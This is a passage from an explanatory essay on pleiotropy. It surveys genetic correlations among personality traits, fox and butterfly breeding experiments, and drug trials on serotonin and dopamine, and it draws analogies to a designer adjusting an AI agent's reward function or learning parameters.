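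Some variants affect something narrower than a Big Five trait. Researchers compared the 12 questions on a neuroticism questionnaire and found many variants that affected all the answers in proportion, as if they acted on neuroticism as a whole. Others were associated with worry, nervousness and tension but not with loneliness or guilt. In the study of externalising behaviour, variants near a gene called ADH1B affected problem drinking and none of the other behaviours. The gene helps the body break down alcohol, so it has few ways to affect behaviours such as how many sexual partners someone has. By contrast, variants in and around FOXP2, a gene involved in how connections between neurons change, were associated with every Big Five trait except openness.

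We can't tell from these correlations alone which kind of pleiotropy causes them. Researchers investigate this with Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited variants as a natural experiment. If neuroticism causes depression, variants that raise neuroticism should also raise the risk of depression, in proportion to their effect on neuroticism. Gupta and colleagues found effects in both directions, with a coefficient of 0.83 from neuroticism to depression and 0.43 from depression to neuroticism.

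The method assumes that the variants affect the second trait only through the first. Horizontal pleiotropy would violate this assumption. The standard calculation suggested that agreeableness protects against depression (−0.22), but a version that allows for some horizontal pleiotropy gave +0.13, which was not statistically significant. Schwaba and colleagues warn that personality is an especially difficult case because its variants have small effects and work through poorly understood pathways.

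### Empathy, risk-taking and jealousy

Warrier, Toro and colleagues (2018), in *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy*, gave the Empathy Quotient, a questionnaire with a maximum score of 80, to 46,861 customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe. Common variants accounted for about 11% of the differences in people's scores. No single variant passed the threshold, but the genome-wide pattern was clear enough to compare with other traits:

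| Trait or condition | Genetic correlation with self-reported empathy |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.45 |
| Anorexia | 0.32 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.19 |
| Autism | −0.27 |

This could mean that a designer who increases empathy will also increase extraversion, or that sociable people describe themselves as more empathetic. Self-reports of empathy are poor predictors of performance on empathy tests, and the genetic evidence is consistent with this. Warrier and colleagues checked the 11 variants most strongly linked to the questionnaire against an earlier study of a test in which people read emotions from photographs of eyes. None was significantly linked to scores on that test, and 7 of the 11 had effects in the same direction, which is no better than chance. The questionnaire also combines understanding what others feel with responding to it. Autistic people tend to have difficulty with the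 first but not the second, so the figure of −0.27 may apply to only one of these two parts of empathy.

The samples for risk-taking are much larger. Clifton, Perry and colleagues (2018), in *Genome–wide association study for risk taking propensity*, studied 436,236 people in Britain and found 26 regions of the genome linked to whether people describe themselves as risk-takers. *Genetics of self-reported risk-taking behaviour* reports strong positive genetic correlations with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Variants that make people more cautious should therefore tend to lower the risk of schizophrenia slightly, and variants that increase self-reported empathy should tend to raise it.

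Body weight provides a test of which kind of pleiotropy is involved. Clifton and colleagues found that genetic variants for risk-taking also tended to raise body mass index. If risk-taking itself made people heavier, perhaps because they worry less about their health, then a variant with twice the effect on risk-taking should have twice the effect on weight. The actual effects on weight were much less regular. The researchers concluded that several shared pathways link the two, so making people more cautious by some other means might have little effect on their weight.

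Genetic overlap between behaviours can reflect a common trait rather than a side effect. *A genome-wide multiphenotypic association analysis identified candidate genes and gene ontology* found genes shared between speeding, drinking, smoking and having many sexual partners, with data on at least 370,000 people for each. If no variants affected more than one of these behaviours, there would be less reason to call risk-taking a trait. Someone editing genes to make a person drive more cautiously without changing their drinking would be targeting something narrower than caution, and might find few variants that affect driving but not drinking.

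Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a given population that goes with genetic differences. It doesn't show whether the genes that influence a trait such as jealousy also influence other traits. Comparisons of identical and fraternal twins give estimates of 30–60% for most personality traits, while common genetic variants account for about 10%. *Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* describes a study of 7,378 Finnish twins and siblings that gave imprecise estimates of the genetic contribution to having more than one partner in a year, about 40% in women and 62% in men. Even exact figures would be the same whether the genes affected only infidelity or also affected sexual desire, impulsiveness and dozens of other traits.

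### A large change in one pathway

The variants in these studies each have a very small effect, but occasionally someone inherits a rarer change with a large effect, which is closer to what a designer does when removing a drive. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe a 66-year-old woman who had hand surgery at a hospital in Inverness. This surgery is normally painful afterwards, but she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol. Her hip had degenerated severely without hurting, and eating Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a pleasant glow.

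She also scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. But she had long had memory lapses, often losing a word mid-sentence or forgetting where she had put her keys. She also frequently cut and burned herself accidentally, and often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning.

The researchers traced this to two inherited changes near each other on chromosome 1. One was a common variant that weakens an enzyme called FAAH. The other was about 8,000 missing letters of DNA, including the start of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. FAAH breaks down several signalling molecules, including anandamide, which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four other people, and roughly three times as much of two related molecules. She had a normal level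 of a similar molecule that the body breaks down mostly with a different enzyme.

Her anxiety and her pain could be connected vertically, since someone who feels no pain has less to fear. But that would not easily explain her memory lapses or why her wounds heal unusually fast. The enzyme more likely does different jobs in different tissues. Animal studies support this, since weakening the enzyme reduced pain and anxiety, sped up healing and impaired short-term memory.

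This evidence comes from a single patient, who reported the memory lapses herself. Her son, who had the deletion but not the weakened enzyme, was also somewhat insensitive to pain, though less than she was. Habib and colleagues could not say how the deletion disrupts the enzyme or which of the molecules matters most for pain.

The case still suggests a risk in reducing anxiety by turning down whatever makes harm feel bad. An agent without that signal might stay calm in an emergency but also fail to notice that it was being harmed.

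### Partner choice can imitate shared genes

A genetic correlation can arise even when no variant affects both traits, because people don't choose their partners at random. *The Genetic Correlation between Height and IQ*, which covers 7,905 people in 2,936 families, found that intelligent people tended to have tall partners (a correlation of 0.18 for women and 0.11 for men). Their children can inherit variants for intelligence from one parent and for height from the other. Over generations, the two sets of variants come to occur in the same people, so a study of height will also find variants that affect only intelligence.

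Border and colleagues simulated two traits that shared no genetic effects, in a population where one partner's score on the first trait correlated at 0.5 with the other partner's score on the second. A widely used method estimated the genetic correlation between the traits at 0.21 after one generation and 0.44 after three, even though the true similarity of their genetic effects remained zero.

Real couples are less alike than that. For mental health conditions, *Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* found typical correlations between partners of only 0.13 to 0.14, whether the conditions were the same or different. So Border and colleagues repeated the simulation with figures from 40,697 British couples and 373,283 Danish ones. Across 132 pairs of traits in the British data, partner choice alone could produce about a quarter of the published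 genetic correlation on average. The share varied widely among pairs of psychiatric disorders, at 21% for anxiety disorders and depression but 83% for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia.

Comparisons within families avoid most of the problem, since chance decides which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues, 2025) used such comparisons to re-estimate genetic correlations for a range of traits and found significant differences for 22 pairs. The correlation between education and body mass index shrank from −0.288 to −0.068. Many other pairs barely changed, so partner choice accounts for only some of the apparent pleiotropy.

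The genetic correlations among the Big Five are probably some of the more reliable ones. Partners resemble each other only slightly in personality, and Schwaba and colleagues report that studies within families give nearly the same results as studies of unrelated people. Neuroticism is a partial exception, because Tan and colleagues found that the variants' effects estimated in the general population correlated below 0.75 with their direct effects. They attribute this mainly to differences in ancestry and environment that the usual corrections miss, though the standard method for estimating genetic correlations removes much of the distortion.

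When partner choice inflates the correlation between two traits, editing one without changing the other looks harder than it is. Adding a variant for height to an embryo would not also add the variants for intelligence that usually accompany it.

### From a genome to a reward function

A designer who edits an AI's reward function can avoid some of this coupling. The body uses the enzyme FAAH in many tissues, so a weak form of it changes pain, worry and memory together. A designer can write separate terms for pain and worry, and edit one without editing the other. But the more closely the AI copies the brain, the less freedom the designer has to do this. In Byrnes's proposal, sympathy and the wish for approval come from the same circuit, so an AI that copied the circuit would also link those two traits.

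In another respect the genome is easier to edit than a reward function, at least in principle. Thousands of variants affect each personality trait, and their effects on other traits point in many directions, so an ideal editor could find combinations whose side effects cancel, as those of A and C did. A reward function with ten adjustable terms offers far fewer combinations. As with steering vectors, a designer who cares about fifty traits would have too few terms to adjust, however cleanly the code separates them.

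Vertical effects are the hardest to avoid. A cautious agent may try fewer things and so learn fewer skills, whether its caution comes from genes or from a number in a program. People also select their own experiences. Schwaba and colleagues found that people with a genetic tendency towards openness more often moved to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods, which may have made them more open still, while those with a genetic tendency towards neuroticism moved to poorer areas. An agent with a stronger reward for novelty would likewise seek out different situations and learn different things from them. No association study can predict what it would encounter and learn, because that depends on its environment.

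The size of the edit also matters. Genetic correlations describe the combined effect of many small differences among people, all within the human range. Removing spite or doubling sympathy would be a much larger change, and effects that add up when they are small may not add up at that scale. Breeding experiments come somewhat closer to an edit of that size because they push many variants in the same direction over many generations.

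## What else changes when animals are bred for one trait?

Breeders change a trait on purpose by choosing which animals reproduce. This tests whether one trait can change alone more directly than comparing individuals who already differ. In the best-known story of side effects, foxes bred to be tame developed floppy ears and white patches, but the evidence for that story is weaker than its fame suggests.

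### Predicting the response

Geneticists predict the result of one generation of breeding with the multivariate breeder's equation:

Δz = Gβ

Here β lists how strongly the breeder selects on each trait, and Δz lists how much the average of each trait changes in the next generation. G is the genetic covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries measure how much the animals differ genetically in each trait, and its other entries measure how much the genetic influences on each pair of traits vary together. The equation has the same form as t = Ms, with selection in place of settings.

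Suppose a breeder wants calmer animals, and calmness has a genetic correlation of 0.6 with body weight:

| G | Calmness | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Calmness | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.6 | 1 |

If the breeder selects for calmness with a strength of 1 and ignores weight, calmness rises by 1 and weight by 0.6. To hold weight steady, the breeder must also select against it with a strength of 0.6. Weight then changes by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and calmness rises by 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, because the breeder passes over some of the calmest animals for being heavy. A designer can make up for the smaller gain in calmness by turning a setting up further, but a breeder has a limited number of animals to choose from and may need about 1.6 generations to achieve what would otherwise take one.

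### The Siberian foxes

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Novosibirsk for tameness alone. He wanted to know why so many domestic animals have patchy coats, floppy ears and long breeding seasons. He reasoned that the genes that control an animal's hormones and brain chemistry also guide its development, so selecting for behaviour might change the body too. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the first 40 years of the experiment.

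Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month, starting when the pups were one month old, an experimenter offered each one food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers put foxes that fled or bit in the lowest class, foxes that tolerated handling in the middle class, and foxes that wagged their tails and whined in the top class. In the later years, only 4–5% of males and about 20% of females went on to breed. The researchers did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any change would come from selection.

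By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters, and the researchers added a higher class for them, the "domesticated elite". According to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, this class made up 2% of the foxes at first. Trut gives 18% for the tenth generation, 35% for the twentieth, and 70–80% by 1999.

As the foxes became tamer, their stress hormones fell. After 12 generations, their blood contained slightly more than half as much corticosteroid as that of a control group, and after 28 to 30 generations the level had halved again. Pups first showed fear at nine weeks or later instead of six. The foxes also matured about a month earlier, had one more pup per litter on average, and had a longer mating season. A few females mated twice in a year, but no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood.

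White patches appeared in the foxes between the eighth and tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and rolled tails, and later by shorter legs and tails. Most of the population became extremely tame, but Trut reports that most of these physical changes remained rare, affecting between a few foxes in 100 and a few in 10,000.

The foxes' tameness toward people also did not always extend to other foxes. When several pups met a handler together, they snarled fiercely at one another as they competed for attention. The breeders had not selected for how foxes treated one another. Trut mentions this only in passing and gives no measurements, but a designer who wanted an AI to be more attached to people would have reason to check whether it also became more possessive of them.

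### Did selection for tameness cause the other changes?

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces Belyaev's foxes to Prince Edward Island, Canada, where breeders had farmed foxes since the 1880s. A photograph from 1922 shows the fur promoter Leo Frank holding one in his arms. The Canadian breeders deliberately selected for white markings, and some of their adult foxes had floppy ears. In 1928 Frank supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian fur industry. So several features attributed to Belyaev's selection existed decades before it began.

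Trut had said openly that the founders came from farms and were tamer than wild foxes, and that some of the odd features also turned up in commercial herds. An old feature can still be a side effect if selection for tameness makes it more common. Lord and colleagues collected the published frequencies:

| Feature | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White markings | 12% | 1% |
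| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The rate of floppy ears, perhaps the experiment's most famous side effect, differs by only 0.06 percentage points. White markings and curled tails became much more common, but chance could explain this. When few animals breed, a variant can spread because the chosen parents happen to carry it, a process called genetic drift. Belyaev bred only one tame population, so he couldn't check whether the same features would spread in another.

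Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether the tamer foxes in the selected population are also the ones with white patches. Lord and colleagues found no such data for any of the features, but they do cite a similar test in rats bred for tameness. If one gene caused both tameness and white spots, rats that inherited one trait should tend to inherit the other, but they did not. In rats, at least, a breeder could probably select for tameness without also getting white spots.

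Some of the other changes may result from tameness itself, which would be vertical pleiotropy. Chronic stress makes captive animals breed less, so a calmer fox could have a longer breeding season even if no gene directly affected both traits. An early study from the experiment found that less fearful foxes bred earlier in the year, and that one fox no longer bred early after it grew more fearful with age. The curled tails may have a similar explanation, because foxes raise their tails when excited.

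Adam Wilkins, an evolutionary biologist who helped popularise the idea of a "domestication syndrome" in mammals, told Gizmodo that Lord and colleagues had misunderstood it. He said the syndrome requires only that domestic species have overlapping sets of unselected traits, not identical ones. He also argued that Belyaev had created a distinctive new population by making rare variants common and combining them. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether selection for tameness or chance made those variants common.

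Wilkins and his colleagues have proposed that the traits are linked through neural crest cells, embryonic cells that travel through the body and develop into many tissues. If selection for tameness favours animals with fewer of these cells, it could change all of those tissues together. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) dispute this as a unified explanation in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*. They list pigment cells, parts of the face and the inner part of the adrenal gland among the tissues these cells form. The corticosteroids that fell in the foxes come from the outer part of the gland, so the hypothesis needs a further step to explain the best-documented change in the foxes' bodies.

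Dominic Wright and colleagues had also replied to the original critique, in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They accept some of its points about the foxes' origins, but call its criteria too restrictive and argue that domestic animals share a small core of traits. They agree with their opponents that there is little evidence of pleiotropy behind the syndrome, which is the point that matters most for changing one trait alone.

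Lord and two of her co-authors, Larson and Karlsson, answer in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that even the small core rests on poor comparisons. They point out that one study of shrinking brains compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which are descended from early domestic horses. They also cite a large study of dogs that did not find the expected links between appearance and behaviour.

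Later work on the foxes supports each side on a different point. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, a study with small samples, found a larger difference in skull shape between wild and farmed foxes than between tame and unselected farmed foxes. Much of the change in skull shape therefore probably came before Belyaev's experiment. But the University of Illinois reports that the Novosibirsk foxes are among the most genetically diverse captive populations, which somewhat weakens the case that drift caused the white markings.

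The calmer stress response is the best-supported side effect, though it may not be a side effect at all. A fox that fears people less should produce less stress hormone around them, so the hormone change may simply be part of tameness. The scoring also makes it unclear whether reducing fear alone would have made foxes affectionate, because a fox needed both low fear and active friendliness to reach the top classes.

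### Selecting against a correlation

The fox researchers selected on one trait and let the others change. Researchers working with the African butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* instead tried to break a correlation between two traits by selecting them in opposite directions. The butterfly's wings carry a row of eyespots, each with a white centre inside a black ring and a gold ring. Butterflies with one large eyespot tend to have other large ones, and the same is true of unusually gold eyespots.

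*Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters* (Allen, Beldade and colleagues, 2008) compares two such experiments, one on the size of a pair of eyespots and one on their colour. The genetic correlation (r) between the two eyespots was 0.58 for size and 0.68 for colour. If the genetic variances are all 1, equally strong selection to increase one eyespot's value and decrease the other's should move each by 1 − r, which is 0.42 for size and 0.32 for colour. The breeder's equation therefore suggests that the eyespots should diverge in both experiments, somewhat more slowly for colour.

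In each experiment, the researchers kept two separate lines for every direction of selection, and bred from the most extreme 35 to 40 females in each line for ten generations. The results were very different:

| | Both eyespots selected in the same direction | Eyespots selected in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.29–0.37 | 0.20–0.44 |
| Colour | 0.10–0.19 | 0.00–0.04 |

The figures show how much each eyespot changed per unit of selection. Selection changed the sizes of the two eyespots in opposite directions about as readily as in the same direction, and the lines soon contained combinations of large and small eyespots that no butterfly in the starting population had. Selection could make both eyespots blacker or both golder, but it barely moved their colours in opposite directions.

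Allen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the wing develops. Cells at the centre of each future eyespot release a signal that spreads outwards and weakens with distance. The surrounding cells turn black where the signal is strong and gold where it is weaker. The size of an eyespot depends on how much signal its centre produces, and each centre has its own genetic controls. The balance of black and gold depends on the thresholds at which the surrounding cells respond, and these seem to be the same across a large part of the wing. A breeder can therefore enlarge one eyespot without changing its neighbour, but any change in the thresholds alters the colour of both.

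The researchers tested part of this explanation by piercing the developing wing at a spot where no eyespot normally grows. The injury makes nearby cells respond as if they had received the signal, and an extra eyespot forms. These extra eyespots were more gold in butterflies from the gold lines than in those from the black lines. Selection on two eyespots had therefore also changed how unselected wing tissue responds.

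This was hard to predict from the measured genetic correlation. The estimate for colour had a standard error of 0.15, so the true correlation could have been close to 1, the value at which two traits cannot be separated at all. Allen and colleagues suggest that the starting butterflies may have differed in how well their eyespots matched because of random accidents of development, which butterflies do not pass on to their offspring. Those differences had made independent change look possible. The same mistake is possible with an AI, because chance events in training may leave two copies of a system differing in caution but not in curiosity, even if every available setting changes both.

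Other explanations remain possible. Past natural selection may have linked eyespot sizes in a way that is easy to undo, or the starting population may by chance have lacked rare variants that affect the colour of only one eyespot. Ten generations of breeding mostly reshuffle existing variants, so failure in that time does not mean that separation is impossible.

One group of related butterflies did eventually evolve differently coloured eyespots on the same wing. Brattström, Aduse-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *A release from developmental bias accelerates morphological diversification in butterfly eyespots*, measured 1,249 males from 288 species and subspecies. In most of them, the two main forewing eyespots matched closely in colour, but in most species of *Heteropsis*, a genus from Madagascar, the rear eyespot had a much wider yellow ring than the front one.

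To find out why, Brattström and colleagues moved the signalling cells from the rear eyespot to places further forward in 473 developing *Heteropsis* wings. A changed signal should have produced a wide yellow ring wherever the cells were placed, but the ring was narrow at the front of the wing and widened where the signal crossed a particular vein. The signal had not changed. The whole wing had once responded to it in the same way, but the rear had evolved its own response.

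A programmer can make that kind of change much more easily by replacing one shared number in a reward function with two. This is harder when the agent learned the shared part, because nobody wrote it and it may have no obvious place to divide.

Even when breeders separate two traits, the resulting animal may function less well. Frankino, Zwaan and colleagues (2007), in *Internal and External Constraints in the Evolution of Morphological Allometries*, bred butterflies whose forewings were unusually large or small relative to their hindwings. Development did not prevent this, but males with ordinary proportions did much better when competing for mates in a natural environment.

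## When a drug shifts one trait, what happens to the rest of the person?

Unlike breeding, which changes which animals are born, a drug can change an adult whose personality has already formed, often within hours. Comparing people who took the drug with people who took a placebo shows what the drug itself did. In humans, drug trials therefore come closest to changing one setting and filling in a column of the cross-effect matrix. Some trials have found very selective effects. But the drugs mostly seem to act on something more basic than a trait, such as how much weight a person gives to a reward or a harm, and a change at that level can affect several traits.

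### How one chemical reaches many circuits

Most neurons signal to specific neighbours, but neuromodulators spread more diffusely and change how large populations of neurons respond and learn. The four best known are dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine. Small groups of cells deep in the brain make them and send branches across much of the brain.

Serotonin has an especially wide reach. Most of the brain's supply comes from the raphe nuclei, clusters of cells in the brainstem whose branches run down to the spinal cord and up to the entire forebrain (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021, *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations*). The body uses even more serotonin outside the brain, to regulate blood pressure and move food through the gut. A pill that raises serotonin acts in many of these places at once.

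The effect also depends on the receiving cell. Serotonin has seven families of receptors, and *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression* counts at least 14 types within them. Even neurons in the same raphe nucleus can respond differently to the same event. Doya and his co-authors describe an experiment in which an unpleasant stimulus made serotonin neurons projecting to one part of the cortex less active and those projecting to the amygdala more active. Artificially activating the second group made the animals more anxious.

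This variety makes a pill unlikely to change only one trait, but it also makes selective effects possible. A drug can act on one type of receptor without acting on the others. In mice, researchers can be even more selective by using light to stimulate only the serotonin branches in one region. When they did this in the orbitofrontal cortex, mice waited longer for food, almost as long as when the researchers stimulated the raphe cells directly. The same stimulation in the nucleus accumbens had no effect on waiting.

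### Doya's four settings

In 2002 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that each of the four neuromodulators controls one quantity in a reinforcement learning algorithm. In a common version of the algorithm, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of how much reward each action will eventually bring. After each action it compares what happened with what it expected, and corrects the estimate:

δ = reward + γ × (best Q available next) − (old Q)

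new Q = old Q + α × δ

It then chooses its next action at random, but favours actions with high estimates. The probability of each action is proportional to e^(βQ).

| Neuromodulator | Quantity | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | The agent raises its estimate of what it just did |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Later rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | The agent sticks to the best-known option and explores less |
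| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, α | New experience replaces old experience faster |

None of these quantities is a personality trait, and changing one can alter behaviour that seems to belong to another. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a textbook by Doya's institute, OIST, gives the rule that an agent whose goal is about n steps away needs a γ of about 1 − 1/n. For ten steps that is 0.9, and for a hundred it is 0.99. Suppose a designer raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 to make an agent more patient. The agent has two options, one that gives a reward of 1 per step indefinitely and one that gives 0.9. When γ is 0.9, the options are worth 10 and 9, and if β is 1, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time. When γ is 0.99, they are worth 100 and 90, and the agent chooses the better one more than 99.99% of the time. The agent is now more patient, but it has also almost stopped exploring. In this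 example the designer can undo the side effect by cutting β to 0.1.

Later research has supported some parts of Doya's proposal better than others. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (Lee, Liebana and colleagues, 2024) reports that decades of experiments support the link between dopamine and prediction errors, though dopamine also affects movement and motivation. For noradrenaline, Doya relied on evidence about brief bursts of activity, which accompany focused behaviour. High background levels accompany distraction and exploration, so when Lee and colleagues built an agent based on Doya's scheme, they reversed his proposed link between noradrenaline and exploration. They left serotonin out of the agent because the evidence did not support any single interpretation of its role.

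Some experiments connect serotonin with patience. Serotonin neurons fire more while rats wait for food, and stimulating them makes mice wait longer. But the stimulation works best when the reward is likely and its timing uncertain, which a simple discount factor does not explain. By 2021, Doya and colleagues had proposed more broadly that serotonin signals how much time and resources an animal has. An animal with plenty of both could be more patient, but could also explore more, learn more gradually, take fewer risks and cooperate. If this is right, a drug that raised serotonin should change these tendencies together. Doya and his co-authors concede that many observations do not fit the hypothesis. In *Activity in human dorsal raphe nucleus signals changes in behavioural policy* (2026), Priestley, Mahmoodi and colleagues still found little consensus about what the main serotonin nucleus does.

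Mkrtchian, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine and serotonin differentially associated with reward and punishment processes in humans*, tested ideas of this kind by combining 68 dopamine studies and 39 serotonin studies in healthy volunteers. The effects below are in standard deviations:

| | Raising dopamine | Raising serotonin |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from or sensitivity to reward | 0.26 | No clear effect |
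| Vigour in pursuing reward | 0.32 | No clear effect |
| Learning from or sensitivity to punishment | No clear effect | 0.32 |
| Discounting of delayed or effortful rewards | −0.08 | −0.35 |

These results form a small cross-effect matrix. Serotonin made people more patient, as Doya had proposed, but it also changed how they dealt with punishment. Dopamine increased patience without that side effect, though only about a quarter as much.

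The figures depend on some strong assumptions. Mkrtchian and colleagues pooled drugs that raise a neuromodulator with drugs that lower it, assuming their effects are mirror images. They also assumed that low doses of certain dopamine drugs have the opposite of their usual action, and the conclusions about reward learning and discounting changed without this assumption.

*Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002), from the same year as Doya's theory, offers a rival theory in which the two chemicals act as opponents. If they were exact opposites, no combination of drugs acting on them could separate the traits they affect. But in *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, an experiment with 90 volunteers, the dopamine drug and the serotonin drug had different but not opposite effects on learning.

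### Less willing to cause harm

A designer who wants a gentler AI might look first at citalopram, an antidepressant that makes serotonin act for longer after neurons release it. NEJM Clinician describes an experiment in which 24 healthy volunteers took citalopram, a noradrenaline drug called atomoxetine, and a placebo on different occasions. They judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to harm one person to save several, and played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer.

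On citalopram, the volunteers were less willing to approve of harming someone and rejected fewer unfair offers. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) attributes both changes to a stronger aversion to causing harm, since rejecting an offer takes money from the person who made it. On this account, the drug changed one trait that affected two kinds of behaviour. This could still be a problem for a designer, because people can more easily take advantage of an agent that won't harm those who cheat it. This link differs from the one Byrnes once suggested, in which a sense of fairness grows out of jealousy.

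Other drugs can produce the same behaviour, perhaps for a different reason. In *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*, Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) found that both drugs made people accept more unfair offers. People on MDMA still punished someone who had treated a third person unfairly, and the drug made their own offers more generous. Gabay and colleagues suggest that the drugs made the relationship with the other player more rewarding. A designer who measured only rejected offers could not tell whether this or an aversion to harm had caused the change.

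Molly Crockett, who led the 2010 experiment, later measured the aversion more directly in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015). Her team gave 89 volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and 86 others either 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or a placebo. Each volunteer then made 172 choices that traded money against mildly painful electric shocks. The money always went to the volunteer, while the shocks went either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger. The computer carried out one of the choices at the end, so the decisions had real consequences.

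The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Leaving out a correction for loss aversion, it values a change in money and shocks as:

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Here κ measures aversion to harm. A person with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and a person with κ close to 1 would pay a lot to prevent one. Each volunteer had one κ for their own shocks and another for the stranger's.

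Citalopram raised the price at which people would accept one more shock from 35p to 60p for themselves and from 44p to 73p for the stranger. Over the whole experiment, people on the drug chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger. The drug made them more considerate, but also more protective of themselves by about the same amount.

The effect was otherwise narrow. Citalopram did not change the volunteers' pain thresholds or loss aversion. A general reluctance to press keys could not explain the results either, because people had to press a key to add shocks in some trials and to remove them in others. Ruling this out matters because *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes a hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back whenever they expect something bad. Crockett and colleagues did find some sign of a more cautious style, since volunteers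 on citalopram sped up less when one option was clearly better.

Levodopa had a different effect. On a placebo, people would pay about 10p more to spare a stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. On levodopa, this difference was no longer significant, and people gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. The result was fairly weak (p = 0.04), and the direct comparison between the two drugs was not significant, so citalopram may also somewhat affect how people weigh themselves against others.

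A single dose of citalopram also affects choices that don't affect other people. In *Serotonin enhances the impact of health information on food choice*, Vlaev, Crockett and colleagues (2017) gave 27 people the same three treatments as in the 2010 experiment and found that citalopram made them pay more attention to whether food was healthy. If people regard unhealthy food as a harm to themselves, this could be the same aversion to harm.

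### Several weeks on an antidepressant

Patients take drugs like citalopram for months, and a setting changed in an AI would usually stay changed too. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave 32 healthy people escitalopram, the active half of citalopram, for an average of 26 days, and gave 34 others a placebo. Both groups then did a long series of tests.

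Escitalopram had no significant effect on attention, memory, mental flexibility, the ability to stop an action, emotion recognition or moral judgement. It did lower reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past rewards and punishments influence the next choice. In one task, volunteers on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. In another, they had to work out which of several options was usually rewarded and notice when this changed. Their error counts did not differ from the placebo group's, but a model fitted to their choices estimated lower reinforcement sensitivity. The drug did not change how quickly they learned from reward and punishment.

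Reinforcement sensitivity, a setting beneath the level of traits, plays nearly the same role in the model as β, which Doya assigned to noradrenaline. Many patients on these drugs report emotional blunting, in which they feel less pain from bad events and less pleasure from good ones. Langley and colleagues suggest that lower reinforcement sensitivity may be part of the reason. They speculate that reduced pleasure might also explain why volunteers on escitalopram had more difficulty reaching orgasm. Lowering reinforcement sensitivity to make an AI less easily upset would also make it care less about success.

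The study seems to show a selective effect, but finding no difference doesn't prove that there is none. With about 30 people in each group, the study was likely to detect only moderate or large effects. The volunteers were also healthy and had an average IQ above 110, which left little room for improvement.

Depression trials, by contrast, have found changes in broad personality traits. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang, DeRubeis and colleagues, 2009) studied 240 patients with moderate to severe depression, of whom 120 took the antidepressant paroxetine, 60 took a placebo and 60 had cognitive therapy. Neuroticism scores could change just because patients were less depressed, since the questionnaires for neuroticism and depression overlap, so the researchers compared patients whose depression had improved by the same amount. Those on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much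 change in neuroticism as those on the placebo, and 3.5 times as much in extraversion.

Feeling better was not enough to change how the placebo patients described their personalities. Their depression scores fell by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18 and their extraversion rose by 0.08, and neither change was significant. Among patients who recovered on paroxetine, those whose neuroticism fell more were less likely to relapse.

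Neither the drug nor the therapy changes neuroticism alone. Paroxetine also changed extraversion, and depression eased with both treatments. NIMH's *Effects on personality may be mechanism of antidepressant effectiveness* notes that the drug might relieve depression by altering personality, or might act on a third factor behind both. A later analysis, *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, found that paroxetine still reduced neuroticism more than a placebo after the researchers adjusted for three measures of psychological symptoms. However, neuroticism could not fully account for the improvement in two of those measures. The changes in personality and symptoms overlap, but neither seems to be merely a by-product of the other.

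*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* found even broader changes in depressed patients. After six weeks, those on escitalopram were less neurotic, less disagreeable, less impulsive and more open. Those who had psilocybin therapy changed in the same four ways and also became less introverted and more easily absorbed in experiences. The trial had no placebo-only group, so some of these changes may have come from recovery from depression or from the patients' expectations.

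### A treatment for movement that changes desire

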